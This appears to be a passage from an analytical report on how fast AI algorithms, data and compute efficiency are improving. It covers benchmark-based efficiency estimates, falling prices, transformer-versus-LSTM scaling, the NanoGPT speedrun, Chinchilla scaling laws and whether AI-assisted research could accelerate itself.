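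Even with complete data, only a few models set a new low for compute at any one score, so a single model can produce an absurd rate. One score level in MIRI's analysis gives 30,000-fold a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 244 million-fold a year (5¹²). Taking the median over many score levels reduces the influence of such cases, so MIRI's 16-fold figure is safer than its 60-fold one.

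Companies also train their models on material that resembles the benchmarks. Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* describes how companies pay experts large sums to write questions and example answers aimed at the skills that benchmarks test, and puts the revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each. A new model might therefore match an old one's score with far less compute and still be worse at everything else. Anson Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical, because improvements partly carry over to other tasks, but says he has no precise way to adjust for it.

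Ho defends a rate of several-fold a year mainly on the grounds that different methods all find it. This agreement is some evidence for the rate, but the methods are not independent. Both recent benchmark studies use Epoch AI's compute estimates, and most of the studies infer progress from whatever models developers happened to release.

### Falling prices for the same quality

Efficiency can also be measured by price. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running three benchmarks on models available between April 2024 and November 2025, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer. Among the models that gave the best score for the money at the time, the price of a given score fell about 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. For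 software repair they had only 13 data points, and the interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a slight rise.

Earlier work found that prices per token fell by up to 900-fold a year. Recent reasoning models use many more tokens per answer, so the price per answer has fallen more slowly.

Cheaper chips and stronger competition account for part of the decline in price. To allow for competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Any company can download these models and run them for customers, so there is little room for large profit margins. Among these models, the price of achieving a given GPQA Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year. Better hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves a 3.2-fold yearly improvement from algorithms.

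This result applies only to the best-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation with every open-weight model in their sample, they found no clear improvement on GPQA Diamond. They attribute this to many developers pursuing other goals, such as faster replies or skills the benchmark doesn't test.

The fall was also uneven. Prices dropped 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may explain much of the difference. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Once an expensive model reaches a new score, other developers can use its answers to train a small model that comes close, and the price of that score falls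 sharply. Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible cause, along with designs that use only part of the model for each token, but they cannot separate the two effects with their data.

Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by overtraining it, which means training a small model on far more text than would make the best use of the training compute. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut inference compute tenfold. The price of an answer then falls even though training took more compute.

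Distillation also inflates estimates of training efficiency, because published figures usually count the compute used to train the small model but not the larger model it learned from. It also improves capability less than other efficiency gains do. If the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distillation can reproduce most of its abilities with much less compute, but Epoch AI notes that it does not let anyone train a more capable model with 10²⁵ FLOP.

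Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because developers were releasing larger models that reasoned for longer. Among the best-value models, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast at a constant price as they did overall.

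## Do the gains come from new algorithms, better data or larger scale?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress don't show which methods mattered. The gains could come from hundreds of small discoveries, a few large ones, better training text, or an old discovery that becomes more valuable as training runs grow. This matters because only some of these gains would continue if compute stopped growing. Several teams have run experiments to try to separate these sources, though on much smaller models than the ones companies train.

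### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They ran ablations on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

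| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for updating the parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Cosine schedule for the size of updates | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

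The separate gains in the table are small, and together they yield less than their product. Gundlach and colleagues built an early-style transformer by reverting everything in the table except the update rule. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as this early version. It was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, although the separate gains multiply to 21.7. They suggest that an old component does unusually badly among parts designed for its successor. Testing components one at a time therefore exaggerates what each one contributed.

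The size of the shortfall depends on the method of comparison. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, so the newer transformer components may overlap much less than the fitted curves imply. With either method, the total advantage over the LSTM is far below 21.7.

Gundlach and colleagues also included rough estimates from other studies for innovations they could not easily test: a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token; a threefold gain from better datasets; and a 1.6-fold gain from better ways of dividing text into tokens. These bring the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small to explain a 22,000-fold gain.

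### How a steeper curve makes the gain grow

Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation for much of the gap when they trained models of different sizes. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer can compare each token directly with earlier ones. They trained both types at sizes from 1.6 million parameters up to 20 or 30 million, and fitted the best results at each level of compute with the formula

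L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated irreducible loss. The exponent α determines how quickly the remaining, reducible loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the early-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the newer components give about the same benefit at every size tested. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller, so ten times as much compute removes only 14% of its reducible loss, compared with about 19% for the early transformer.

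That difference compounds. To match an early transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33. The efficiency gain is the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's, so it grows as C^0.33 and slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase. Putting the published constants into the formula gives these values:

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Loss above 1.9 | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
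|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.82 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14× |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.87 | 6.3 × 10¹⁹ | 63× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.24 | 2.8 × 10²² | 280× |
| 10²² | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300× |

Only the top row is close to the range of the experiments. Within that range, Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold advantage for the modern transformer over the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and a 29-fold advantage at a loss of 4.4.

### Two innovations and 88% of the gain

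Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model, and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. They attribute 352-fold to the switch to transformers, 3.7-fold to a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6-fold to everything else, mostly mixture-of-experts models. These factors multiply to roughly this total.

Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues calculate each one's share from logarithms. The two largest together give 352 × 3.7 ≈ 1,300, and

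log₁₀(1,300) / log₁₀(3,360) = 3.11 / 3.53 ≈ 0.88.

Their figure of 88% is therefore correct, with 72% from the transformer and 16% from the better balance. The published curves for the LSTM and the early transformer also give a gap of about 1,400-fold at this amount of compute, which is close to 1,300-fold given the rounded exponents.

The better balance between model size and training text corrected a 2020 recommendation by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI to use most of any extra compute for a larger model. By their formula, a run with ten times the compute should have 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow roughly equally. Developers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model Hoffmann's team trained to test it. The two rules give nearly the same efficiency at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the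 gap widens in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7-fold gain from a formula, assuming that developers had followed Kaplan's advice, though they acknowledge that for many models nobody knows what rule the developer used.

If most of the gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress can be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain from switching to transformers was about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute and 352-fold at 2023 levels. A statistical study of improvement over time would count this growth as new algorithmic progress, though it requires no new algorithm. Byrnes (2026) describes it in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* as "milking ever more advantage from the one-time LSTM-to-Transformer switch".

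The rate of progress also depends on the reference model. If developers kept training the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute every year, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM would grow about 63% a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation. But the rate would be zero if the reference were an ordinary transformer, because the advantage would stay at twofold. Both rates are correct, but only the comparison with current models shows whether anyone has found a new improvement.

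Small developers have gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period. By comparison, hardware would improve 32-fold in a decade under Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density about every two years.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The estimate for 2023 applies to a run with 65,000 times as much compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI describes this as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" and points out that how strongly the gains depend on scale might itself change at larger scales. Gundlach told Ho that the team had too little compute for larger experiments.

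Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the exponents 25% larger or smaller, keeping the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two large innovations still accounted for most of it in every case. The statistical error on each exponent is much smaller than the change they tested, at most 0.001, but it doesn't include the effect of poor tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve.

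The paper's estimate of the total gain has changed between versions. Articles about the paper often quote a gain of more than 20,000-fold, which comes from an earlier version and applies to larger runs of about 10²³ FLOP. Extending the current estimate to that scale gives roughly 6,500-fold. The earlier figure seemed to explain all of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain, but the current estimate leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could account for the gap.

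The evidence for scale dependence is stronger than the evidence for the total, because the gap between the LSTM and the transformer more than tripled within the range of the experiments. Scale dependence may also be more common than Gundlach and colleagues assume. They treat the gain from mixture-of-experts models as twofold at every scale, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute. The studies disagree on its size, as one estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

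None of these experiments covers post-training. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, suspects that reinforcement learning also depends on scale. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards when it succeeds, so a model too weak to succeed at any of them has nothing to learn from. Nobody has yet measured how the efficiency gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

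### The case for better data

Larger scale cannot explain all of the gains. Anson Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is the more likely reason.

Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for a large part of what people call algorithmic progress. Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. Qwen3 performs far better, though the two have practically the same architecture and training setup. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages. Alibaba used a larger dataset with a lot of synthetic material (text that AI models write for training), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions like those in benchmarks. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child drilled for an exam. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum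 posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't include them.

The example doesn't isolate data quality, because a larger dataset also takes more compute to train on. Millidge writes from experience in the field and admits that, without detailed evidence, the argument is "theoretically just vibes".

Ho finds synthetic data and distillation the most convincing part of the case, because both can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a small model. But some of the studies that found very fast progress tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, so Ho is not sure this explanation is enough.

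Millidge proposed testing this directly by training old and new model recipes on old and new datasets, all with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran almost exactly this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They chose one published recipe and one public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest dataset to the newest was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much.

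The gains from better recipes and better data also overlap. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold gain in efficiency, but when Patel and Han changed the recipe and the dataset together, efficiency rose only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect and a data effect accounts for 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But two changes can affect scores independently without their compute savings multiplying, as is clearly the case here.

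Patel and Han give several reasons why the result might not apply to the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to read it many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. Some gains from data may therefore shrink with scale, whereas the gains from transformers grow.

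Patel and Han also think their measure undervalues work on architecture. Much of that work made very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, a benefit that hardly shows up in small experiments. Their measure may also undervalue data, because they did not test synthetic data or examples written by experts, which are central to Millidge's argument.

Gundlach only partly accepts Millidge's view that data is the main source of progress. Karpathy could match GPT-2 with less text partly because OpenAI had repeated its text many times and probably chose a poor balance between model size and data. Gundlach concludes that how developers use data may matter more than its quality, and guesses that better text alone, at a fixed dataset size, produced only a two- to fourfold gain. Gundlach is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialized tests such as FrontierMath,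 a set of very hard mathematics problems.

Repetition probably doesn't explain Patel and Han's larger figure. At the commonly recommended 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, fewer than the roughly 9 billion in their 2019 dataset. A likelier reason is that the newer data suits the benchmarks. The 2025 dataset's makers filtered it with a program trained to predict which text improves a model's performance. Patel and Han tested models mostly on multiple-choice questions, and they expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would give very different numbers.

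### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible, gives a detailed record of progress with the data held constant. Every contestant uses eight H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a standard collection of web text, and can use no more than about 124 million parameters per token, as in the smallest GPT-2. Contestants may change the architecture, the update rule and the low-level code. According to METR (2026), 36 people set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31-fold. Better use of the chips accounts for a factor of only about 1.1, and the remaining factor of about 28 came from using fewer operations.

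Gundlach treats the starting point as equivalent to the methods of 2019 and spreads the gain over the seven years to 2026, which gives about 1.6-fold a year. Counting only the 22 months of the contest would give about sixfold a year, but the longer period is the better choice because the early contestants were mostly catching up with published research. METR sorted the records by where each idea came from. Techniques copied from elsewhere made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing techniques multiplied the speed by a further 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun multiplied it by another 1.6.

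One of those inventions, an update rule called Muon that a contestant introduced in the third record, has since been used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Most records involved simpler changes. For example, one contestant made training about 30% faster by adopting a newly released software library for attention. METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. This pattern is much closer to a steady accumulation of small gains than to the two large jumps that Gundlach and colleagues describe.

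Scale alone may explain the difference. Speedrun improvements save about as much in a model with 1.5 billion parameters as in one with 124 million, or slightly less, so they don't become more valuable as models grow. The speedrun rate of 1.6-fold a year also matches the 1.58-fold that Gundlach interpolates from the ablation study for runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, though partly by luck. The ablation figure covers 2012 to 2023 and comes mostly from the switch to transformers, which GPT-2 already used. For 2019 to 2023, which both sources cover, the speedrun rate implies a 6.8-fold gain and the ablation study only 2.9-fold. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only in the contest and that the ablation study missed some real innovations.

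At first sight, the speedrun rate also conflicts with the 700-fold gain for 2019 to 2026 that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The two figures measure different things:

| Gain, 2019 to 2026 | Per year | What fell | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28× | 1.6× | Operations | Loss, model size and data |
| 300× | 2.2× | Operations, including savings from better data | Model size; benchmark score for the data gain |
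| 700× | 2.5× | Training time | Loss and hardware |
| 600× | 2.5× | Cost in dollars | Benchmark score |

The 700-fold figure comes from an analysis by Parker Whitfill, which METR cites. It is the reduction in training time on the same hardware, so it includes every change that lets a chip do more operations per second. Whitfill estimates that the number of operations needed fell 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, which is about the same as Gundlach's estimate. Over seven years, that compounds to between 27- and 41-fold. The remaining factor of roughly 17 to 26 comes from changes such as FlashAttention and 16-bit arithmetic, which chips perform much faster than 32-bit arithmetic. These changes contributed little to the speedrun's gains because its first contestants already used them.

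The 600-fold fall in cost comes from Karpathy's calculation, quoted in Willison (2026), that matching GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. That fall includes the effects of cheaper hardware and better training text, which the 700-fold figure leaves out, so the two figures are similar only by coincidence.

### What happens if compute stops growing

If capability, now written C, rises in step with effective compute, then C = A · T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms can then raise capability without limit while compute stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case of scale dependence:

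C = min(A, T) · T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is 100, in units that make the two comparable. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 leaves capability at T², or 10,000, because T is now the smaller number. If compute (T) then grows to 1,000, capability rises to 1,000,000, because the developer can now use the better algorithms. In this model, even a brilliant automated researcher would soon stop making progress without additional compute for training.

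Cunningham and colleagues offer the formula as a limiting case, and nobody has shown that AI development follows it. The limit should affect small training runs first, yet speedrun contestants have kept finding improvements to runs that take less than two minutes.

They also suggest that the past may be a poor guide, because growing compute may have led developers to methods that suit large scale. A laboratory that expects ten times as much compute next year has little reason to look for methods that work best in small runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a strong incentive to look for them, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. The speedrun offers some support for this, since people who had to work at a small scale invented useful methods. But their inventions made training only 1.6 times as fast, and most of the speedrun's gain came from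 ideas that others had developed.

Forethought argues that scale dependence could change forecasts in either direction. If past progress relied on growing compute, progress with constant compute should be slower than the usual estimates suggest. But a whole set of algorithms that nobody can test now might become useful in training runs far larger than today's, and the historical rate of progress is weak evidence of how many there are. Ho leans towards expecting a slowdown, reasoning that if methods that greatly improve performance without more compute were easy to find, researchers would probably have found them already.

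If algorithmic gains depend strongly on scale, a limit on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model would fall more slowly. Restricting research while compute keeps growing would be less effective. To illustrate this, Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the transformer before 2026. With today's computing power, even a badly built transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers would almost certainly notice it.

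## How much capability does ten times more training compute buy?

If developers keep the same training recipe, they can predict a larger model's loss fairly accurately before training it, but predicting its capabilities is much harder. The return on ten times as much compute therefore looks very different depending on whether we measure it in loss, in benchmark scores or in the length of task a model can finish.

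### The Chinchilla scaling law

For their 2022 Chinchilla study, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the scaling law given earlier:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, L is the loss, E the irreducible loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

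Training compute is about 6ND, so with a fixed amount of compute a developer can only afford a larger model by using less text. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, because a small shift of compute in either direction then gains no more than it loses. If the developer keeps this balance as compute (C) grows, the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The exponent is

0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154.

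Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, to 10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70 of its previous value. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154) ≈ 90 times the compute.

These constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula did not fit it. The reported confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Intervals that tight would have needed more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Their own fit makes compute somewhat more valuable:

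| | 2022 fit | 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| α and β | 0.34 and 0.28 | 0.35 and 0.37 |
| Exponent for compute | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss removed by 10× compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | 90× | 49× |

The corrected formula gives a predicted loss of 1.82 + 0.16 + 0.15 = 2.13 for the earlier example of a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens. With ten times the compute, the developer could make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times as large, and the loss would fall to 2.03. The typical probability that the model gives to the right token (the geometric mean) would rise from 11.9% to 13.2%. Even a perfect model would reach only 16.2%, because text is partly unpredictable.

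The constants also depend on the data, the training recipe and the range of model sizes. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues on far smaller transformers, ten times the compute removed only about 19% of the reducible loss.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter a lot or hardly at all

A fall of 0.1 in loss is averaged over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to an arithmetic problem. If the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1% to 99%, the model has practically learned arithmetic, but its average loss falls by less than 0.005. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount.

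Long tasks can magnify small improvements. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its attempts. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90%. But going from 90% to 91% per step makes almost no difference, since the model still fails more than 99.9% of the time.

Real failures are less random than this. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In METR's tests, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third. Many failures therefore seem to come from something the model cannot do, and making it a little more reliable at everything else would not fix them.

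Benchmark scoring adds another distortion. Scores follow an S-shaped curve, so the same improvement in capability could raise a score from 2% to 5%, from 50% to 73% or from 98% to 99%. The ECI should reduce this problem.

### The slope of the ECI

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how the ECI rises with compute by fitting a line to Epoch AI's data on many models. The slope was roughly 6.5 ECI points for each unit increase in the logarithm of training compute. They don't state the base of the logarithm, but they use 6.5 as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for each 1% change in another, with capability defined as e^ECI. That is correct only for natural logarithms. One unit is then a 2.718-fold increase in compute, and a tenfold increase gives

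6.5 × ln 10 = 6.5 × 2.303 ≈ 15 points.

A doubling gives about 4.5 points. If the fit had used base-10 logarithms, a tenfold increase would give only 6.5 points.

Fifteen points is probably too high for compute alone. Newer models tend to use both more compute and better algorithms, so the slope of a line through models of different ages can include some of the algorithms' contribution. The slope of 0.168 that Ho and colleagues took from the Llama models avoids this, because the models in each family share a training recipe. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 20 ECI points, or 0.68 to 0.84 on Ho and colleagues' scale, depending on the version of Claude. Converting the slope with these figures gives 9 to 11 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute.

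A recent pair of models also fits the lower slope better. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 166, 16 points above GPT-5. It used about nine times as much training compute, if GPT-5 used a fifth as much as Grok 4. At 15 points per tenfold increase, compute would account for nearly all of the gain, leaving about two points for a year of better algorithms and data. At 9 to 11 points, it would leave between 5 and 7, which is easier to reconcile with the measured rates of algorithmic progress. One pair with uncertain compute figures is limited evidence, and each Llama family had only four models, but 10 points, half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, is a safer estimate than 15.

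Ho and colleagues also found that time horizons rise exponentially with their capability score. Their formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The formula and the Llama slope together imply that ten times the training compute should make a model's time horizon about four times as long.

### Older evidence from chess, weather and proteins

Researchers found similar returns in other fields before language models became important. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) draws on decades of records on computer chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained 49% to 94% of the improvement in performance, depending on the field. In each field, steady gains required exponentially more computing power. If ten times the computing power improved a forecast by a certain amount,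 the next improvement of that size needed another tenfold increase.

Whether this counts as a poor return depends on the unit. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, where every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The ECI has the same property, because its formula also converts differences in capability into odds of success. Weather forecast errors, though, are measured in degrees, which don't convert to an exponential gain in this way, and each further improvement really does take more compute.

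### Time horizons and the growth of compute

From 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder set. In March 2025 the best figure was about one hour.

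Part of the earlier growth was easier to achieve than it looked, because tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. This cannot explain the recent figures, because leading models passed 30 minutes before the recent acceleration, and Nguyen and Fithian found that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need.

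Training compute has not accelerated in the same way, and the record for the largest known run has recently grown more slowly than before.

This is awkward for the best-known forecast of what a compute slowdown would do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms. It assumes that better algorithms also depend on spending on compute, since researchers need it for experiments. Compute and time horizons had both grown at constant rates since 2019, and under these assumptions the two rates must be proportional. If compute doubled half as often, the time horizon would take 14 months to double instead of seven.

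With OpenAI's own projections of its future compute as input, the model predicts in one case that AI systems will reach a time horizon of one month at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend would suggest.

The slower growth of the record training run does not refute the model by itself, because laboratories also use compute for experiments. OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, or roughly fourfold a year, which is close to the old trend. At that rate the model predicts an unchanged doubling time, but the actual time has almost halved, so something else has been adding to progress, possibly reinforcement learning or AI systems that help with research. The model assumes that AI research assistants cannot sustain faster progress without more compute. The long delays it predicts depend on that assumption, which has become more doubtful.

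### Does compute still predict performance?

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that additional training compute yields less and less capability. Hooker points to small models that outperform much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, beats BLOOM, with 176 billion, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beats Falcon 180B. Hooker attributes this to better data, post-training, distillation and architecture, and notes that scaling laws predict loss much more reliably than performance on real tasks. On this view, a developer with a fixed budget may gain more from better methods than from a larger training run, and a government that regulates models by training compute is measuring the wrong thing.

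These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than about size. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3 8B is 22 times smaller but used only about five times less compute. It is also the newer model, so the comparison mainly shows that methods improved. Using the newer methods with five times the compute would still have produced a better model.

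Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tested this more systematically, using data on 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Training compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance among the leading models. It explained much less among the others, and a single company could produce two models that differed more than 40-fold in compute efficiency. Hooker is therefore right that compute alone is a poor guide to how good an arbitrary model will be, although it still predicted well which models led the field, at least until 2025.

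### When do gains start to compound?

If more capable models help to find better algorithms, one gain could lead to the next. Cunningham and colleagues call this loop self-sustaining if progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or compute. Their condition for it multiplies three elasticities:

- the return to research, or how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each 1% increase in research effort;
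- the response of research effort to AI capability;
- the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

If the product is greater than one, each improvement leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates. If it is less than one, the effects die away.

For the return to research, they divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both as roughly threefold a year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. For the response of capability to efficiency they use the ECI slope of 6.5, on the assumption that better algorithms are interchangeable with more compute. Almost no data exist on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculate what it would have to be:

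1 × ε × 6.5 > 1, which gives ε > 0.154.

This is where their threshold of 15% more research productivity per ECI point comes from. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic 15% more productive.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding agent Claude Code. Studies at the time found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point, or 9%.

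The fourfold figure comes from staff estimates of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase in the gain per point. If the fourfold gain had all come from the last eight points, the rate would be 19% per point, well above the threshold.

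The threshold itself is just as uncertain, because it depends on two figures that other estimates contradict. A return of 2.1 corresponds to Anson Ho's best guess that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, and a slope of 4 is the low end of the Llama comparison:

| Return to research | ECI points per 2.718-fold gain in efficiency | Required gain in research productivity per ECI point |
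|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 15% |
| 2.1 | 6.5 | 7% |
| 1 | 4 | 25% |
| 2.1 | 4 | 12% |

The 9% estimate is above one of these thresholds and below the others. Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster without efficiency also growing faster, the return to research is lower and the threshold is even higher.

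### Evidence since September 2026

In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the main finding, which is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

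The doubling is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for that lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

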